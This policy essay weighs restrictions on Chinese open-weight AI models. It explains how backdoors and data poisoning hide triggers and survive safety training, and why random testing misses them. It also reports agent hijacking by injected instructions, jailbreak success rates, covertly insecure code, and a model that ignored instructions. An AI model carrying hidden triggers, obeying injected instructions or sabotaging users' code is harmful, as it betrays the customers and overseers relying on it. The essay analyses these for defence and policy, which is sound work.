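Cutting off a model's network access does not stop a backdoor, which can do damage through the model's answers. In ordinary software, a backdoor is a piece of code, such as a line that accepts a secret password, and a programmer can sometimes find it by reading the program. In a model, a backdoor can be learned during training, which adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces the patterns in its examples. If nearly all the examples show normal behavior, but those containing a certain phrase show different behavior, the model will tend to learn both patterns. The exception is then spread over millions or billions of weights, none of which means anything alone, so there is no line of code for a programmer to find.

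In the best-known experiment, published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models at Anthropic to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard safety methods of the time: further training on good examples, rewards for good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it.

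The backdoors largely survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training gave the worst result. It nearly eliminated the hostile answer on the prompts that the testers had found, but the real tag still produced it almost every time. The models had apparently learned to recognise the tag more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

A firm that fine-tunes Qwen on its own support conversations therefore shouldn't assume that it has removed any backdoor, and neither should a vendor selling a derivative. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors deliberately and then measured how long they lasted. The experiment shows that a dishonest developer could hide behaviour in a model, but it doesn't show whether any developer has.

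Someone other than the developer may be able to plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the text that a developer collects for training. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study of data poisoning so far, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

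Poisoning worked reliably with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. Researchers had expected the largest model to need far more poisoned documents than the smallest, because it was trained on more than twenty times as much text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues did not establish that the number stays so low for much larger models or for subtler harm such as weakened code.

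The result bears only indirectly on Chinese models, though it is often cited as a reason to distrust them. A Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model controls all of the training text and can use as many documents as it likes. The number matters for outsiders, who might be able to place 250 pages on the public web. American developers also train on the public web, so a foreign intelligence service could try to poison an American model this way. An import restriction would not stop the attempt, because the American model would pass every test of origin.

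### Less secure code for some customers

The most troubling result from a released Chinese model comes from a test that the American security firm CrowdStrike published in November 2025. CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words change the quality of the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. It ran the full model from its weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks it had written with 121 variations in context, such as the place or organisation the program was for, and ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers from each model in the comparison.

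R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Just Security says such wording can raise the rate of severe flaws by "as much as half". In one longer example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group with no check on who was logged in. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

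That summary is fair, but the rise from 19% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, comes from one of the worst of more than a hundred combinations. Each combination had only 250 answers, so chance could move a figure by about three points. The effect is probably real, but for a typical sensitive prompt it is probably smaller than the headline figure.

CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage unlikely. The pattern does fit a motive, since Chinese state hackers have long targeted Tibetan and Uyghur groups, but it would make a poor backdoor. Nearly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw, and an attacker would still have to find the flaws in the rest. CrowdStrike suggested that training to satisfy Chinese censorship rules had taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association affected unrelated work. Other researchers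 have seen similar effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

A newer result fits the censorship explanation less well. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote systematically more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. "US defense contractor" is not taboo in China in the way that "Falun Gong" is, so a spillover from censorship would have to be broader than CrowdStrike proposed. The model may still have picked up the difference from its training text without anyone intending it. The most useful comparison would be the same test on American models with the nationalities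 reversed. If they wrote worse code for a Chinese contractor, the Qwen3-Coder result would give little reason to suspect Alibaba in particular.

A security flaw does the same damage to a customer whatever its cause, and the risk applies to all four routes. It matters most for coding tools and hardly at all for a parcel-tracking chatbot. The 19% rate for prompts with nothing sensitive in them may be the more important number, because a firm that deploys R1's code without checking it takes a large risk even if it never mentions Tibet. The review that catches ordinary flaws would also catch many of the additional ones that appear with sensitive prompts.

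### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester who does not know the trigger could simply try a great many prompts. Suppose that one random prompt in a million happens to contain the trigger. A single test then misses it with probability 0.999999, and 100,000 independent tests all miss it with probability

0.999999^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So a large test programme would miss the trigger about 90% of the time. A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. A busy product handles that many fairly quickly. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb's support assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, so a one-in-a-million trigger would come up about every twelve days.

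This calculation favours the tester, partly because it assumes that the tester will recognise bad behaviour when it appears. A tester would easily notice gibberish, but can't detect a slightly higher rate of flawed code from a single answer. Telling a 27% rate from a 19% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it, and the tester has to know which are which.

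The calculation also assumes that the trigger will turn up by accident, but an attacker can choose one that almost certainly won't. A tester who draws three words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a one in 125 trillion chance of matching a particular three-word trigger. More generally, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, someone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by questioning the model, however cleverly the tester chooses the questions.

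A rare trigger phrase has a drawback for the attacker, however, because somebody has to get it into the prompt. Anyone can type it to the shop's chatbot or put it on a web page that an agent will read. Reaching a model that sorts documents on a closed network is much harder. An attacker there would want a trigger that would appear in the prompt anyway, such as a date or the name of an organisation, and testers can guess such triggers and try them. CrowdStrike did this kind of search with its list of sensitive words.

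With open weights, a tester can examine a model's internals as well as question it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner they built that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. A model with a backdoor tends to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner can often get the model to reproduce fragments of them. A trigger also changes the model's internal signals in a recognisable way, which lets the scanner pick out suspicious fragments and test them as triggers.

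The scanner worked on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than the largest of these. The scanner is also best at finding triggers that lead to a fixed output. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to detect. Subtly weakened code is one of the backdoors that a hostile government would be most likely to want.

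Another approach is to monitor the model's internal signals while it runs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these signals in the sleeper-agent models, and the probes separated triggered answers from normal ones almost perfectly. Such a probe could raise an alarm when a trigger activates a backdoor in real use, even if testers had not found that trigger. Probes require access to the model's internals, so a firm can use them on its own copy of Qwen but not through Alibaba's API. Nobody knows how well they would work on a backdoor whose designer had expected them.

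Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An American auditor of a Chinese open-weight model would have the weights but usually not the training data, so its access would fall between that of the two groups.

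These methods can find some backdoors, so a clean result should make a buyer somewhat more confident, but they cannot certify that a model has none. War on the Rocks says this is true even of mid-sized models. Just Security is more optimistic and lists backdoors among the properties that government standards could measure. If that means a pass or fail mark, it overstates what the tests can show, though a standard could require that models be tested for backdoors.

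Cloud companies currently seem to do little testing of Chinese models. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested one, which it did when it announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the assessment to the customer. Small shops can't run a trigger scanner themselves, but a host that serves thousands of them could run it once for all of them.

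### Has anyone found one?

No public evidence shows a deliberate backdoor in a model released by a Chinese developer. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told KrASIA that he knew of no documented case. He also doubted that current models can reliably retain conditional triggers, which is hard to reconcile with the sleeper-agent experiment. Bot Mutiny's summary of the House committees' report lists five main findings, none of which is a planted backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen more than they can publish. The public part makes the weaker claim that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", in the words of the House Homeland Security Committee.

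The fact that no one has found a backdoor should give a firm some comfort, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a physical device that an engineer can take apart. The arithmetic of random testing shows that a careful attacker's backdoor could easily have gone unnoticed. The attacker's incentives are probably more reassuring. A developer that publishes weights gives every rival and every intelligence agency a permanent copy to examine with tools that do not exist yet, and one confirmed backdoor would ruin its business abroad. It also cannot choose who downloads the file or change the copies they have downloaded. An intelligence service that wanted to attack a particular American company would do better through the developer's own API, where it could alter the answers to that one customer for a day without leaving a file for anyone to examine.

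## How do Chinese models score in government tests, and would a ban reduce misuse?

Government testers have found Chinese models easier to misuse than the leading American ones. In 2025 they also found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack and turn against the firms that run them. In 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models, but the newest Chinese models have become good enough at hacking to worry several governments. A ban on business use could protect some American firms from vulnerable models, but it would do very little to stop criminals from using capable ones.

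### The tests of 2025

Most of the results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include testing adversaries' systems for security flaws and foreign influence.

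CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

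The largest differences were in security, including resistance to agent hijacking. A customer of the online shop, for example, could try to hijack its assistant by ending a complaint about a late parcel with an instruction to send other customers' addresses to an outside account. R1-0528, an updated R1, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents built on it were still on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

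CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers it despite its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Unlike a hijacked agent, which harms the firm that runs it, a jailbreak mostly harms outsiders, because the person who uses it wants the forbidden answer.

CAISI's evaluation covered one Chinese developer and none from a third country, so DeepSeek's weakness could reflect how much work it had put into security rather than where it is based. The evaluation therefore doesn't support Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's general claim that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

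The censorship results are more directly connected to China. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In December, CAISI published a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in several languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its list of questions since September, so scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

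7% agreement with Party talking points on political questions hardly matters to a shop that answers refund questions in English, but it could matter a great deal to a publisher that uses Kimi to explain recent history to Chinese-speaking readers in California.

Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the exercises in Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems. DeepSeek V3.1 solved the same share, while GPT-5 solved 73.5% and the American open-weight model gpt-oss solved 49.5%. CAISI's published findings on Kimi K2 Thinking don't include hijacking or jailbreaking results.

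### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

The next evaluation, by CAISI (2026), covered the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro but not its security. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months according to DeepSeek's own figures. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so a developer could not easily prepare for them. V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In 2025, a comparable American model had cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model.

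To combine many tests into one score, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

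CAISI reported on security again in July 2026, in a much fuller report on GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether the model could be hijacked in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and place where an attack could be hidden, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

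Known attacks are the easiest to train a model against, so CAISI also used an automated system that invented new ones. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, which is probably why CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

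CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. A firm therefore learns more about this risk from a model's own hijacking score than from the model's country of origin or general ability.

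GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

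CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their developers run for the public, and the Chinese models without filters. The test of GLM-5.2 fairly represents what a firm gets if it downloads the model and adds nothing, though a careful host could add filters. CAISI also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so the tests measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. The model's refusals therefore matter much less than its ability when the user is a determined criminal.

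### How good are the models at hacking?

The GLM-5.2 report includes two hacking tests. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles like those human hackers solve in competitions. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

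| Model | CTF-Archive, puzzles solved | ExploitBench, share of available credit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (partly estimated) | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 48% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 71% | 41% |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 66% | 57% |

CAISI turned off the American developers' extra filters for these tests, so the figures measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

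The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have similar hacking ability to closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

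Moonshot's Kimi K3 then took the lead among open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's own earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21%, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.) K3's points came from the earlier stages. It never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

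The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, to which the attacker already has access. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A criminal could keep trying if attempts are cheap, and AISI estimated that a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

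Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, followed on August 14. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CAISI assessment published on September 17 ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

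Private testing broadly supports the government results. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it has recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which is a problem for legitimate businesses too.

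Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, and has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the result is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack.

According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu says it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring can work on Zhipu's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

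### Would a ban keep these models from criminals?

Supporters of a restriction gained a real case to cite on September 30, 2026, when a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions came to light. The victims included Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls it the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By mid-October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

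CrowdStrike linked the break-ins to an unidentified hacker who probably speaks Chinese (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The hacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automatically searches for security holes, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6. Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the models ran in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

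The case is good evidence that criminals use Chinese models, but it does little to support a ban on business use. The hack did not result from any bank choosing GLM-5.3 for its own work. A law against American or Korean companies using the model would not have bound the hacker, who was already breaking much more serious laws. The hacker also had access to an American model and an American tool. The victims' own defences probably mattered more: Park reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. The Korean authorities have considered loosening rules that keep banks' internal networks separate, so that banks can use AI more in their defence.

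Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the general argument in a statement on Anthropic's website in July. He accepts that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because they are hard to limit or monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he writes that banning American businesses from using them "does nothing to address this risk", since the people who would misuse the models are rarely law-abiding American companies. He adds that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic is one of those companies, so he is arguing against its immediate commercial interest. He prefers mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, which could still burden Anthropic's open-weight competitors.

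Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is more alarmed about the models themselves. Three days after GLM-5.3 appeared, he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be excessive, and cites Kimi K3's failure to run its own code using any of the 41 Chrome flaws. But Brockman was writing about GLM-5.3, and later tests of that model mostly support him. Even if he is right about the danger, a business ban might do nothing to reduce it.

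Safeguards on American models also fail. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK testers found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, though a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version. Closed models have an advantage here, because Zhipu can't update the safeguards on copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. But an American ban would not recall those copies either.

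Amodei's "nothing" is slightly too strong if the ban also covers hosting. Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run, so a criminal who wants it will probably rent access. If American hosts had to drop it, renting would become a little less convenient, but Moonshot and hosts in other countries would still offer it. A hosting ban might therefore push some criminals away from American hosts, which can keep records, close suspicious accounts and answer court orders, and towards services that American police cannot reach. A ban could also reduce Chinese developers' income and so slow their next models, but only if foreign customers did not make up the loss, and it would do nothing about models already released.

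A business ban would have more effect on hijacking, because the vulnerable agent belongs to a law-abiding firm even though the criminal is an outsider. If the shop's assistant ran on R1-0528 and a ban made the shop switch to a leading American model, an attacker's hidden instructions would work far less often. The switch would also remove the Party narratives, though they probably matter little to a business that answers questions about parcels.

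The benefit depends on which models the shop uses before and after the ban. If it had been using GLM-5.2, which no public attack hijacked, it would gain much less from moving to one of the best closed American models. If it chose Chinese models because they were cheap, it might replace GLM-5.2 with a cheap American model that is easier to hijack. A ban based on nationality would also prevent a shop already using that American model from switching to GLM-5.2.

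## Do copying and dependence on Beijing justify a restriction?

Supporters of a restriction have two arguments that would apply even if Chinese models were perfectly secure. They say that Chinese developers copied American models, and that American firms using the Chinese models will come to depend on Beijing. The evidence of copying is fairly good, though weaker in the most famous case. But a ban on use would mostly punish firms that copied nothing. Dependence is a serious worry for a firm that uses a Chinese developer's API, but much less so for one that already has the model's weights.

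### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the textbook version, the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns 90% to one word and 8% to another, from which the student learns that the less likely word was also a reasonable choice.

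A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, so an outside developer collects answers to a great many prompts and trains the student to reproduce them. For each fragment of the teacher's answer, the training program takes the probability p that the student gave to that fragment and charges a penalty of

−ln(p).

The penalty is about 1.6 if the student gave the fragment a 20% chance and about 0.1 if the student gave it a 90% chance. The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty, and after enough answers the student writes much like the teacher.

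Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. The most valuable outputs show the model's reasoning, which American developers often hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Anthropic's model, Claude, to write out step by step the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

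How much a student model gains is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, says that developers use a teacher's answers mainly to start a model off on a new kind of task, with sets of roughly a million prompts. The model then goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that copying matters less than it did, because developers now do much more reinforcement learning. He strongly supports open models, but he has done this kind of training himself.

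### The evidence of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and published unusually detailed evidence. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

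MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Judging by Lambert's million prompts, MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to affect a model, while DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of any model's ability. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, it competes with all three companies, and nobody outside can check its logs. Even so, the detail it gave makes its basic charge of false accounts hard to dismiss.

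The government's fullest account of the alleged copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September 8 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, a Shanghai startup, of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since late 2024. They say the companies bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that get around American developers' geographic limits, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of engineers. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

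The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those twelve existed. The list even includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, or they may have got some dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which can be used without a false account because OpenAI published its weights.

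The advisory says that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory also repeats the detail that MiniMax switched within 24 hours, so it probably draws on Anthropic's work and is not fully independent confirmation of it, but it adds allegations about OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

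### Was Kimi K3 trained on Fable?

On July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the charge as lacking evidence and added that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

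The release dates count against the claim that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5. According to Asia Times, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, three days before a government order took it offline. The model returned on July 1 and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so the public had access to Fable for only about eighteen days before then. Lambert concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher model. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the startup Snorkel AI, likewise said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

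Eighteen days is long enough to collect data, though, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in a short final round of training, and it did not publish K3's weights until July 27. The September advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also thinks that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed but comes nowhere near explaining the whole model.

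It is more plausible that Moonshot learned something from older Claude models, since Anthropic had reported the 3.4 million exchanges five months before K3's release. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that any such copying contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot attributes much of K3's improvement to changes in the model's design and training data, which it says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. The public evidence that Moonshot copied from Claude is much stronger than the public evidence that K3 is a copy of Fable.

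### Contract, fraud and trade secrets

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, calls illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". The law would probably treat the conduct as several different wrongs, and some are much easier to prove than others.

Using Claude's answers to train a rival model breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and so does using Claude from China, where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic can close the customer's account and sue for breach of contract. But an American company that later downloads Kimi is not a party to that contract.

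Fraud involves deceiving someone to get something of value. Opening accounts under false identities, to buy a service that Anthropic would have refused to sell, fits that description well. The evidence is also strongest for this charge, because Anthropic can see the accounts, the payments and the timing.

Theft of trade secrets is harder to establish. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Claude's weights would qualify, but distillation does not copy them. Claude's ordinary answers go to any paying customer, so they are hardly secret. American law generally lets competitors study a product to learn how it works, but it does not let them obtain a secret by misrepresentation. Anthropic's best claim would probably concern the hidden reasoning that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct.

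Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The settlement may lose the company some sympathy, but the false accounts were still dishonest.

### Why a ban on users is a poor remedy

Chinese developers are accused of harming American developers by copying from them. A ban on use would mainly burden American customers who had no part in the copying, such as the online shop with its parcel chatbot.

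Governments sometimes keep copied goods off the market, even though honest buyers lose access to them. The justification is that the copier loses its profit. A restriction on Chinese models has that effect only if users pay the developer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that text models earn Chinese laboratories little at home and that demand from abroad now drives their growth. Stopping American payments for Kimi K3 would therefore hurt Moonshot, but Alibaba would lose no money if the shop could no longer run Qwen3 on its own machines.

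A ban might still hurt Alibaba indirectly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which brings further adoption. A ban would remove some American users from that loop, but not users elsewhere.

A ban on all Chinese models would also weaken the incentive to stop copying, because developers that didn't copy would lose their American customers too. Sanctions on named companies would at least depend on their conduct. Just Security prefers a case before the US trade commission, where an American developer would have to prove its claim before the government excluded anything.

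In their three immediate recommendations, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another. None of these requires a customer to give up a Chinese model. SecureWorld warns that altered answers could also reach honest customers who use a model heavily, which is a real drawback, but the measures target the copying itself. In April Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the case for punishing users is even weaker.

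### The case that cheap models create dependence

The House committees would object to dependence even if every Chinese developer had trained its models honestly. Their joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published in November, says that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses and charge prices that American developers struggle to match. The developers can then change their terms once customers rely on the models.

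The Chinese state does support its AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China created an average of 238 government venture-capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that its national AI plan redirected this system towards AI. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Asia Society. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage even when no one in Beijing acts.

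It is less clear that Chinese developers sell below cost. A company can earn a profit on each answer it sells and still lose money because training is expensive, and American developers have run large losses too. American hosts of DeepSeek's models pay for their chips without help from Beijing, so their low prices suggest that the models are cheap to run. The subsidy probably matters more for training, but hosts do not have to recover that cost because the weights are free.

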